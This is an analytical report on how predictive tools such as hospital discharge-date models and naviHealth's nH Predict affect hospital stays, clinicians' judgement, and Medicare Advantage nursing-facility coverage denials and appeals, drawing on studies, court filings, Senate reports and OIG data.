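| Levin and colleagues | Trend before and after the tool arrived | 4 units; 12,470 patients in the accuracy test | Over 12 hours shorter on two units, no change on two | Not among the results in the abstract |
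| Kutz and colleagues | Trend before and after, compared with other hospitals | 7 hospitals and 75 hospitals; 493,486 admissions | 10.5 hours shorter after a year | Neither readmissions within 30 days nor deaths in hospital increased |

Levin and colleagues used an interrupted time series, tracking the average length of stay over time and checking whether the trend changed when the tool was introduced. Stays became shorter on one general medicine unit and on a unit for patients on heart monitors, but not on the surgery unit or a second medicine unit. The researchers attribute some of this variation to how the units carried out the programme. Each unit also had its own model, so the predictions may have been more useful on some units than on others. Several of the researchers own equity in the company that developed the software.

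The predictions on those units produced many false alarms. Specificity, the share of patients not about to leave whom the model correctly identified, ranged from 0.48 to 0.80. At the low end, the model wrongly flagged 52 of every 100 such patients. Staff who can quickly dismiss a flag may find the tool useful, but no hospital could safely discharge patients based on its predictions alone.

In the Swiss programme, emergency staff estimated a discharge date soon after the patient arrived and noted anything likely to delay it. Ward physicians reconsidered the date every day. Nurses scored the patient's need for care after hospital, and social workers contacted nursing and rehabilitation facilities early where necessary. Stays shortened by 0.9 hours a month relative to the trend. The study was not randomised. The researchers invited hospitals they already worked with or that used the same records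 system, and they had no data on deaths after discharge. But it is the only one of the three evaluations to report readmissions and deaths while staff were using the tool, and neither rose.

The Swiss teams shortened stays by 10.5 hours using human estimates, not far short of the reductions at Hartford and on the two units where Levin and colleagues saw an effect. The patients and health systems differ too much to isolate the software's contribution by subtracting one figure from another. Still, the Swiss result makes it hard to credit the algorithm with most of the effect elsewhere. Setting a date, naming the obstacles and checking both every day may account for much of the reduction, whoever supplies the date. Kombert credits Hartford's 5% reduction jointly to the predictions, the standardised meetings, the physicians' expected dates and a policy of assigning doctors mainly to one unit.

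Hospitals also studied such meetings without prediction software. *Impact of Discharge Rounds on Patient Flow and Hospital Outcomes* reviews 38 studies of them, including five randomised trials. To isolate what a model adds, a hospital could run the same meetings on all its units and show the prediction in only a randomly chosen half. The evaluations at Hartford and in Levin and colleagues' hospital units did not do this.

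### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite better evidence against it. Because of this bias, a doctor with full authority to reject a predicted discharge date may still fail to notice that she should. The experiments below tested doctors and other health professionals on diagnosis, mostly from images, not discharge.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8%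 for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

The researchers had deliberately built up the readers' trust and then planted errors in 30% of the remaining cases, so the figures do not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reported a milder result after recording participants' answers to radiography images before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the feedback was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6.

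Whether a tool helps overall depends on how often its advice is right. If correct advice raises accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowers it by 4.8, advice that is right three times in four would raise accuracy by about 9 points on average. That average can hide the cases that matter most to a hospital, because the loss falls on the patients for whom the advice is wrong, and an unnecessary extra day in hospital does a different kind of harm from a discharge that comes too soon.

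A predicted discharge date is also harder to check than an algorithm's reading of a mammogram, because a radiologist can look at the image again but a doctor can't verify in advance when a patient will be ready to leave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is difficult to verify, and that explaining the output does not reliably prevent this. The outcome may not reveal a bad forecast either, because sending a patient home on the predicted day makes the forecast look accurate.

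In both experiments, the less experienced participants were the most easily misled. This complicates Hartford's reasoning, because Kombert hopes the tool will help less experienced doctors who keep patients too long. A junior doctor who drops needless caution because of the model may also drop caution that is warranted. It would help if she set a date before seeing the prediction, because others could then see whether she changed it and ask why. Siwicki does not say whether Hartford's doctors do this.

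### When advice turns into pressure

Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow a forecast without pressure from anyone. But she may also follow a forecast she is confident is wrong because keeping the patient has become awkward or would have bad consequences for her. Hospitals already have several of the conditions that could produce this pressure.

Bed shortages are well documented. *Discharge before noon* describes crowded emergency departments and insufficient hospital capacity as normal, and reports that many institutions have responded by trying to discharge patients earlier in the day, with unclear effects on length of stay and readmissions. At the Gloucestershire hospitals with the prototype described in the last section, long-stay patients made up about 4% of admissions but 34% of bed use, according to NHS England. When patients are waiting in corridors, a manager who sees that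 the model predicts a discharge tomorrow has a reason to ask the doctor for that bed. This use of the alerts is plausible, but the evaluations above do not document it.

Payment rules also encourage earlier discharge. Switzerland has paid hospitals a fixed amount per stay, based on diagnosis, since 2012. Kutz and colleagues write that this gave hospitals a further incentive to shorten stays and raised concerns about safety. A hospital paid this way gains from an early discharge much as a Medicare Advantage plan gains from a short stay in a nursing facility. Kombert said Hartford typically aims to shorten stays by 1% to 2% a year, though he described this as a goal for the organisation and not a quota for each doctor.

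The practice of comparing doctors with one another predates these models. Zemencuk, Hofer and colleagues (2006), in *What effect does physician "profiling" have on inpatient physician satisfaction*, studied whether profiling affected physicians' job satisfaction and their patients' length of stay. Hospital dashboards are often associated with shorter stays. *Clinical and economic impact of digital dashboards on hospital inpatient care* reviewed many kinds of dashboards, not only those that rank doctors. Of its 43 findings on length of stay, 28 showed a reduction, 16 of them statistically significant, and five showed an increase. The reductions need not come from pressure on doctors, since the reviewed studies also point to faster antibiotics for sepsis and earlier palliative care.

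Hartford documents only one of these conditions in its own use of the tool, a duty to explain departures from the predicted date. Siwicki reports that the network added the model to its meetings "to support accountability to the planned discharge date". A mismatch leads to a discussion, one stated aim of which is to reduce unnecessarily long stays. The tool is still advisory by the definition used here, because the physician needs no permission to keep her date and Kombert describes no penalty for doing so. He calls the tool a "discharge consultation" and says that physicians, nurses and case managers still decide.

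Even so, explaining a date takes time, and a doctor with 20 patients may start choosing dates that nobody will question. Hartford could detect this by recording how often doctors move their dates closer to the model's after seeing its prediction, and how many of those patients return to hospital. It would be especially important for the teams to question dates earlier than the model's as closely as later ones, because if doctors have to defend only the later dates, they can avoid the discussion by sending patients home sooner.

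The pressure would be much stronger if a hospital ranked its doctors by how many days their patients stayed past the model's predicted discharge date and tied pay or promotion to the ranking. Neither Siwicki nor Becker's Hospital Review reports that Hartford does this. The practice would require little new technology, since the software already stores each patient's predicted and actual discharge dates. It would resemble the target that naviHealth reportedly set for its own staff.

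## How did an advisory prediction come to constrain staff inside an insurer?

The company says a naviHealth care coordinator can approve more days in a nursing facility than nH Predict estimates without asking a physician. Former employees say that coordinators who tried this too often got into trouble, because after 2020 managers treated the estimate as a date to meet. The company denies using the tool to deny care or giving staff incentives to do so. But both sides agree that the estimate helps determine when a stay is reviewed, and the timing of reviews can affect who loses coverage.

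### How a continued stay review works

NaviHealth began reviewing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. NaviHealth took the name Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The fullest official description of its reviews is in declarations that its staff signed under penalty of perjury in February 2026 and that UnitedHealth Group filed with its court memorandum.

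According to Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, the forecast gives the coordinator an idea of when the patient might leave and what help she will need, so there is time to arrange home care, order safety devices or plan for her to live somewhere else. It also helps the coordinator choose the date of the next review, when the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director.

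Andrea Vogler, who oversees the medical directors' training, says new directors train for eight to twelve weeks, partly on the Medicare criteria they apply to referred cases.

The medical directors handle both prior authorization and continued stays, and there is roughly one for every 16 nurses and therapists. They see only the cases these colleagues refer, so a coordinator who cannot deny coverage still decides which patients could be denied it.

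### Frances Walter's stay

The clearest example of a physician citing a forecast among the reasons for ending coverage is the case of Frances Walter, which Ross and Herman (2023) reconstructed from records they obtained. In June 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, Walter, who lived alone in an apartment, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage its members' nursing home care.

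NaviHealth's staff repeatedly referred to the 16.6-day estimate as they assessed whether she met the coverage requirements. Two days before the denial, a medical director cited it again in asserting that she no longer qualified. On day 17, Security Health Plan stopped paying and concluded that she could return to her apartment, although she was in severe pain and still could not dress or use the toilet without help.

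Walter stayed in care, which she paid for first with her savings and then through Medicaid, and was eventually able to put on her own shoes with her arm still in a sling. More than a year after the denial, a federal judge found the insurer's decision speculative and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. She died shortly before Christmas 2022. Security Health Plan declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law.

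The records show that the physician cited the forecast, but not whether the decision would have been different without it. They are still hard to reconcile, at least for 2019, with naviHealth's statement to Ross and Herman that it does not use the tool to make coverage determinations. The performance target cannot explain the case because it was introduced later. A forecast could therefore influence a denial before managers put any known pressure on staff to follow it.

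### From guide to target

NaviHealth had a financial interest in short stays from the start, because it originally offered to manage Medicare Advantage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital discharge and share any savings with their plans. Even so, several former employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm had been useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs. They objected to how managers applied it after Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, took over.

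Optum hired many more clinical staff and standardised their training and their answers to coverage questions. According to the former employees, the new standards often favoured the cheapest type of care and the projected discharge date. Managers objected when staff tried to extend a stay past that date, and questioned whether employees who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

Patrick Conway, formerly Medicare's top clinician, ran the Optum unit that oversaw naviHealth. He favoured lean management, a method from Toyota's factories for cutting low-value work, and he argued that most people would rather recover at home. One former coordinator agreed, adding that patients at home face a lower risk of infection. In a 2022 paper, Conway and colleagues reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% on average per episode of care. That figure does not show how much of the saving came from cutting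 days of care that patients needed.

According to training documents that Ross and Herman obtained, coordinators were to raise the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Managers audited the logs of these conversations. If a nurse at the facility argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, coordinators were to reply in part that the projections were already based on a comparison with similar patients around the country. One suggested question was, "Why would this patient be any different?"

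A naviHealth spokesperson said that the instructions were not absolute and were meant to draw out evidence for a continued stay. A nurse can answer the question with such evidence, but the forecast is presumed correct until she shows otherwise. Of the 100 invented patients described earlier, 38 would be "different" in this sense.

### What a 1% target means

Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth gave coordinators a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. The new target appears in one coordinator's performance goals and in a presentation to a larger group of employees, which also gave coordinators' monthly results. They met the target early in 2023 but missed it in the summer.

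The target applied to an average across patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. For one patient with Walter's forecast, the margin would be tiny:

- 1% of 16.6 days = 0.166 days, or about four hours.
- 3% of 16.6 days = 0.498 days, or about 12 hours.

Insurers pay for these stays by the day, and one extra day exceeds a 16.6-day forecast by 6%. A coordinator could therefore give a patient more time only if other patients left early enough to make up for it. One coordinator told Ross and Herman about a caseload of 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one recent week. If 27 patients each had a forecast of 16.6 days, the 1% target would allow about four and a half extra days in total. One patient who needed ten more days would use more than twice that.

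The naviHealth spokesperson said that the target draws on company-wide data. An average over hundreds of thousands of stays varies far less by chance than an average over one coordinator's patients. If the 27 patients came from the invented group, whose average need exactly matches the forecast, and the coordinator let each stay as long as necessary, chance alone would put her over the 1% margin about 44% of the time. Over a year, with some 600 patients, it would still do so about a third of the time. A 1% margin could be a reasonable check that forecasts and stays agree across the whole company, but one coordinator could reliably meet it only by shortening some stays or by having patients who happened to leave early.

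It is less certain that the change from 3% to 1% made the goal harder. The 2023 document counts "short stays", which end when a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, but the 2022 document does not mention them. If naviHealth left them out in 2022, including them would have given coordinators more days for their other patients. For example, if a patient with a 16.6-day forecast got worse and went back to hospital on day 6, her coordinator's figures would have improved, freeing up 10.6 days for the others.

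### What happened to coordinators who missed it

The target's existence is well supported, since two internal documents contain it and the company disputes how managers used it but not that it existed. The evidence about penalties is weaker. Former coordinators told Ross and Herman that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The company replied that it considers many aspects of an employee's work, and that supervisors would look for the reasons an employee missed the target and would not judge her on that figure alone.

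Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in the spring of 2023, is the only former coordinator the reporters name. She said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late, which she blamed on her daily caseload. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve. Her account supports the claim that the target counted in decisions about staff, but it cannot show that missing the target alone was enough to get someone fired.

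Managers also tracked how many of each coordinator's patients appealed. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her, "Your appeals are high", and asking whether she was finding out why patients appealed. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, so a coordinator had reason to worry about appeals as well as the extensions she approved herself. NaviHealth said it may ask patients why they appealed in order to understand unresolved problems and improve its service.

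Better evidence may emerge from the lawsuit over nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group argued that coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant because coordinators do not deny coverage. It instead offered documents showing that it does not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approve or deny. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota called the documents about coordinators "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce the coordinators' evaluation, pay and disciplinary records going back to November 2017. The court extended the company's deadline in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

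In another of the February declarations, Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth, says that employees' personnel records do not include managers' notes and generally leave out informal reprimands. For a dismissal, the record may contain only a code such as "involuntary". Lynch's record might therefore confirm that the company dismissed her without showing how much the target mattered in the decision.

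### How the date of a review can shape a denial

The forecast's influence on review dates is the best supported of the ways it could affect coverage, because Druga describes it under oath. Accounts differ on how much freedom coordinators have in setting those dates. Druga says they use clinical judgement, while Ross and Herman report that naviHealth directed coordinators to time reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected.

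The timing of reviews matters because coverage can be denied only when someone reviews the stay. Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, and reviewing physicians deny coverage to one in 20 patients who still qualify. If her only review falls on day 25, she has a 5% chance of losing coverage too soon. If the algorithm instead projects a 17-day stay, and her coordinator therefore refers the case on day 15 and every three days after that, she faces five reviews before day 30. If each carries the same independent risk, her chance of wrongly losing coverage rises to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

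The physicians in this example need not have seen the forecast. Each could apply Medicare's criteria in good faith and make the same occasional mistakes, while the forecast determined how many chances they had to make one. The tool could therefore affect denials even if, as the company says, physicians do not use it to deny care.

The same mechanism can protect a patient, since a forecast of 30 days may spare her several early reviews. Some reviews are necessary because Medicare requires facilities to assess patients periodically. If physicians never made mistakes, extra reviews would end coverage only for people who no longer qualified. The harm caused by the timing therefore depends on how often the physicians are wrong, and naviHealth has not published their error rate.

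One former coordinator told Ross and Herman that a supervisor instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review could start again. She said another denial almost always followed. Gary Bent, a brain surgery patient, received his third denial a few days after his wife won a second appeal. NaviHealth said that a new denial can follow a real change, such as the installation of a wheelchair ramp, and that in other cases the company simply disagrees with the outside contractor that decided the appeal.

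Bent's case also shows that a discharge date could change. NaviHealth first told his wife that he would leave on 4 July 2022, halfway through the eight weeks of rehabilitation that his doctors expected. She said that the call came before the facility's staff had evaluated him, although naviHealth's stated policy is to run the algorithm only after that evaluation. The company dropped that date and issued its first denial on 23 July. The first date led the family to begin planning for a discharge that his doctors thought premature, although it did not determine when coverage ended.

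### What the physician has in front of her

It is harder to establish whether medical directors use the forecast. In the court memorandum, UnitedHealth Group's lawyers write that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict" and cite Druga's declaration. But Druga swears only that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care, and that only medical directors issue denials, applying Medicare's criteria. Neither she nor Vogler says whether directors see the forecast when they review a continued stay.

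Druga says that from 2019 to May 2023, staff who referred a prior authorization request for nursing facility care to a medical director also ran an nH Predict report. This partly supports the account of a current and a former employee, who told Ross and Herman in 2023 that naviHealth had used the algorithm to screen such requests until that summer. The company had declined to address this claim directly. Druga does not say that the directors read the reports or gave them any weight, and the lawyers maintain that the directors never relied on the reports to deny care.

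Beyond Walter's case, the evidence on continued stays is indirect. In internal messages from 2021, coordinators complained that physicians were denying coverage to patients the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients needed more days of intravenous antibiotics when the algorithm indicated that they could go home. Medicare counts such treatment as skilled care, but Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the nonprofit Medicare Rights Center, cautioned that nobody could say whether the denials broke the law without knowing the details.

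A supervisor responded to complaints about one physician by saying that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". These messages are better evidence of careless review than of reliance on the algorithm. A physician who skims a long file may rely on a precise-looking forecast, as research on automation bias would suggest, but she may also miss the prescription and deny coverage without considering the forecast. A senior clinical manager said that naviHealth did not know of the complaints and trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

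### Who has to agree to a longer stay

Formally, a coordinator can approve more days without anyone's permission. But Lynch and the other former coordinators told Ross and Herman that most of their requests to extend a stay failed, and that staff were sometimes afraid to ask. This is odd, because coordinators who could approve the days themselves would not have needed to ask.

A few explanations are possible. When coordinators could not establish medical necessity, they may have been referring the case, as the company's procedure requires, and arguing for approval. Managers may have expected staff to clear extensions with them even though no written rule required it. Or the practice may have changed, since Druga's declaration describes what coordinators are allowed to do in 2026, whereas the former employees were describing the years up to 2023.

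One of Lynch's examples is a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not manage the stairs at his home when his projected discharge date arrived. A manager told Lynch to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to "butt bump", meaning go up and down the stairs sitting. The facility's director of rehabilitation replied that he was not safe on the stairs. The episode shows how hard a manager might press to keep to the date, but Lynch herself thought Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay, so an extension might have been refused anyway.

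This constraint is the least documented. No published figures show how many extensions coordinators sought or obtained, and the evidence is mainly a few former employees' recollections and the 2021 messages. If their accounts hold for naviHealth's coordinators generally, the forecast was binding on them in the sense used here, because the consequences made it impractical to depart from it. The forecast remained advisory, though with considerable pressure to follow it, if coordinators could routinely approve the extra days and explain a missed target without consequences.

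### Coverage rules that did not come from the forecast

NaviHealth also had internal rules about admission to nursing facilities. According to documents that Ross and Herman described in December 2023, frontline reviewers could not approve requests for several groups of patients and had to send them to a physician. These groups included most permanent nursing home residents, patients with wounds, patients moving from a long-term care hospital, and patients whose dementia or other cognitive impairment affected how much they could take part in or benefit from daily therapy.

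These rules depended on a patient's category rather than on how long similar patients had stayed. If a nursing home resident broke her hip, her case went to physician review even if she needed the same daily therapy as a patient who lived in a house. NaviHealth later made exceptions for some residents, such as those with a new feeding or breathing tube or on intravenous antibiotics, but employees said the exceptions covered only a small minority.

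A current and a former employee said that when they had to refer cases to physicians, the physicians denied most of them. The company rejected this but said it did not know its denial rates. It said these cases tend to be complicated and need a doctor's expertise. Referring a difficult case to a physician is not in itself a denial, and without the rates it is impossible to tell whether the rule worked as a safeguard or as a way of refusing care.

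On 8 November 2023, naviHealth told its reviewers that they no longer had to follow the restrictions and could use more discretion. It attributed the change to an internal review that found frontline staff could handle more of the cases. Ross and Herman note that federal audits of insurers' denials were due to begin in January, but the company said that greater federal scrutiny had not prompted the change.

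A patient with dementia who never got into a nursing facility may have been refused under a rule that applied regardless of nH Predict. If so, her denial is not evidence that the algorithm's forecast was wrong, and withdrawing the forecast would not have helped her. For nursing home residents, reviewers could now approve care if a separate tool, InterQual, indicated that they met Medicare's criteria. The current employee said managers still asked staff to log approvals for these residents in a spreadsheet, though the company's spokesperson said she did not know about the request. The employee refused, objecting that managers could not grant discretion and then "want to watch everything".

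## What do denial and appeal figures show about the algorithm's influence?

Former naviHealth employees describe pressure to end nursing home stays on the day nH Predict forecast, but they cannot say how many patients lost coverage because of it. Official figures cover far more people. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing admissions rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials from June 2024 that patients appealed. Both figures concern prior authorization of admissions, but the best documented use of nH Predict comes after admission, when a coordinator sets the date for reviewing the stay.

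### Denials at three insurers, 2019 to 2022

For the 2024 report *Refusal of Recovery*, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage enrollees. The companies also gave the staff yearly counts of prior authorization requests for skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. Insurers do not have to report these counts to regulators. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy than skilled nursing facilities do, and long-term acute care hospitals treat critically ill patients who need extended care.

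| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare: skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare: inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare: long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana: skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana: inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
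| Humana: long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS: skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS: inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS: long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for the three kinds of facility together rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9%, 16.3% and then 22.7%. Its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% because post-acute requests are a small share of the total, so a regulator who saw only the overall rate would have missed the change.

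Weighted by the number of requests, Humana's combined rate rose from about 21% in 2019 to 25% in 2022, and CVS's rose from about 24% to 26%. UnitedHealthcare's rate was therefore far below those of its two largest rivals in 2019 and slightly below them in 2022.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought naviHealth in May 2020, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calls 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. The timing suggests that naviHealth may have contributed to the rise in denials, although the skilled nursing denial rate had already tripled in 2020, before a committee agenda announced the move to naviHealth in March 2021. It is not clear how much of the work naviHealth was doing before then. Allysia Druga, the naviHealth vice president, has said under oath that its staff were running nH Predict on some admission requests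 from 2019, though she may have meant requests to other insurers as well.

The ninefold increase in the skilled nursing denial rate also stands out less when compared with other facilities in percentage points. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose by 11 points for skilled nursing, 28 for inpatient rehabilitation and 30 for long-term acute care. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals. If that is true, something else raised denials there and could also have raised them for skilled nursing.

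Humana is a useful comparison because it had used naviHealth since August 2017, under a contract that used nH Predict's earlier name, LiveSafe. But Humana denied a smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019. The pandemic complicates the comparison, since Humana suspended prior authorization for skilled nursing in parts of the country during 2020 and 2021. Still, hiring naviHealth did not by itself raise an insurer's denial rate.

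### What the Senate report found about automation

In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested an "Auto Authorization Model" that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff to review. Staff handled cases faster in the tests and denied more of them, according to committee minutes that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained. The explanation in the minutes was that staff had found evidence against approval that the original reviewers missed.

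This is the report's most direct evidence that automation can raise denials even when only people issue them. But the tool was not nH Predict, and the minutes do not state how much denials rose or show that the test included post-acute care. The company may also be right that earlier reviewers had overlooked good reasons to refuse, in which case the extra denials corrected their mistakes.

CVS developed a model that could only approve requests, but its tests show that such a model can still put some patients at a disadvantage. The company counted an automatic approval as a "mistake" if its staff would have denied the request. The mistake rate was 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions and 5.2% for post-acute admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions, but only 2.0% of the post-acute ones. Nearly all post-acute patients would still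 have needed a human reviewer's approval. CVS did not use the model for real admissions until May 2023, so the model cannot explain the figures in the table.

Evidence about nH Predict itself is more limited. According to notes to a January 2022 presentation, a naviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm decided admissions. The report also describes a 16.6-day forecast followed by a denial on day 17, but this is probably Frances Walter's case rather than a second example.

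The investigators found no evidence of how much predictive software affected Humana's denials, but they did point to training. In late 2021, more than 100 reviewers attended each of two sessions on long-term acute care. The sessions stressed the high cost of this care and suggested how to explain denials. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals then rose from 49.5% to 61.4%. The sessions may not have caused the increase, but insurers can clearly encourage denials without an algorithm.

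### What the Inspector General counted

The Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits federal health programmes, published two studies in June 2026. They cover prior authorization requests that the 19 largest Medicare Advantage companies, or their contractors, processed in June 2024. According to Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), which reprints a MedPage Today article, these companies had 29.3 million members, 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment.

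HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that the insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing admission. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed naviHealth denials.

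Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of other patients' requests. OIG examined these denials after the nursing home association LeadingAge told it that members were seeing more of them, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley noted that NaviHealth's denial rate for residents was nearly 50% higher than that of other insurers (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). NaviHealth had dropped its special restrictions on residents seven months before the study period. Those restrictions did not come from nH Predict's forecast, so if habits left over from them explain part of the gap, the algorithm did not cause that part.

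The companion study is HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Insurers denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and reversed 43% of those denials on appeal. For long-term acute care, they denied 65% of requests and reversed 36% of the denials on appeal. NaviHealth processed more than a third of these requests and denied 68% of its inpatient rehabilitation requests and 73% of its long-term acute care requests, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

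OIG recommended that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. It also asked CMS to find out why denial rates vary so much and to fix the problems in first reviews that lead to so many reversals. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), CMS has since begun a pilot to collect more detailed data and expects to require such data from 2027, but the data will not be available for several years.

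Blumenthal and Hawley argue in their letter that the burden on post-acute patients has, if anything, intensified since the earlier Senate report. The evidence for UnitedHealthcare is mixed. Its skilled nursing denial rate was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, a small difference given that one figure covers a full year and the other a single month. Over the same period, its denial rate fell from 71.4% to 66% for inpatient rehabilitation and from 83.7% to 71% for long-term acute care. Humana's skilled nursing denial rate, by contrast, more than doubled, from 6.3% to 13.5%.

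### Between 17% and 99%

The 95% overturn rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it does not show what share of all denials were wrong. According to counts reprinted by Awesome Capital, insurers denied about 13,500 skilled nursing requests. Patients appealed 2,445 of these denials, and insurers reversed 2,313 and upheld 132. Patients did not appeal the other 11,000 or so, and nobody reconsidered them.

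Of 13,500 denials, 2,313 were reversed on appeal and 132 were upheld. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 17% and 99% of all denials were wrong. The low end assumes that every unexamined denial was right, and the high end that every one was wrong. The appeal figures alone cannot narrow this range. The overall error rate would be about 25% if one in ten unexamined denials was wrong, and about 58% if half were.

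KFF gives the appeal rates for the other facilities, so the same calculation works for them.

| Facility | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Lowest share of denials that were wrong | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term acute care | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

On appeal, insurers reversed skilled nursing denials more than twice as often as rehabilitation denials, but the minimum error rates differ by only four percentage points because patients appealed a larger share of the rehabilitation denials.

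Appealed denials probably differ from the rest. A hospital case manager who knows the coverage rules is more likely to contest a denial that plainly breaks them than one she expects to be upheld. If most people choose appeals this way, the denials that no one appealed were wrong less than 95% of the time. But some patients with strong cases give up because they are confused, exhausted or alone. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that the center's helpline often hears from people who do not know how to begin an appeal or are unable to. Decisions took about six days on average, and 17% of those who appealed waited ten days or more. A patient with a strong case who needs rehabilitation now may go home instead of waiting in hospital.

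An earlier OIG study avoided this problem by examining the files of denied requests whether or not anyone had appealed. It found that 13% of the prior authorization requests in a sample of 2019 denials met Medicare's rules and should have been approved, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In 2021, Medicare Advantage patients appealed only 11% of denials but won more than 80% of those appeals, according to the Medicare Rights Center. The gap between 13% and 80% is a strong reason not to apply the overturn rate on appeal to all denials. The 13% covers every type of care, though, and OIG found that wrongful denials were especially likely in a few areas, including post-acute care. OIG plans to review a sample of post-acute case files, which should narrow the range of 17% to 99% considerably.

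### Why an insurer might reverse a denial

A reversed denial may still have been reasonable given the file the first reviewer had. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that OIG had disregarded the context of the denials, including missing documents, Becker's reported. Suppose a hospital requests a nursing facility stay for a woman with a repaired hip but leaves out the therapist's notes. One physician could reasonably refuse the request, and a colleague could approve it once the notes arrive. The patient would still have lost several days, even though she qualified all along.

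Internal emails partly support this explanation. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed how to collect adequate clinical information earlier, and at its January meeting it acknowledged that post-acute appeals and reversals were high. The company's own procedures may have contributed. NaviHealth instructed staff who took requests by phone, "Do NOT guide providers or give providers answers to the questions."

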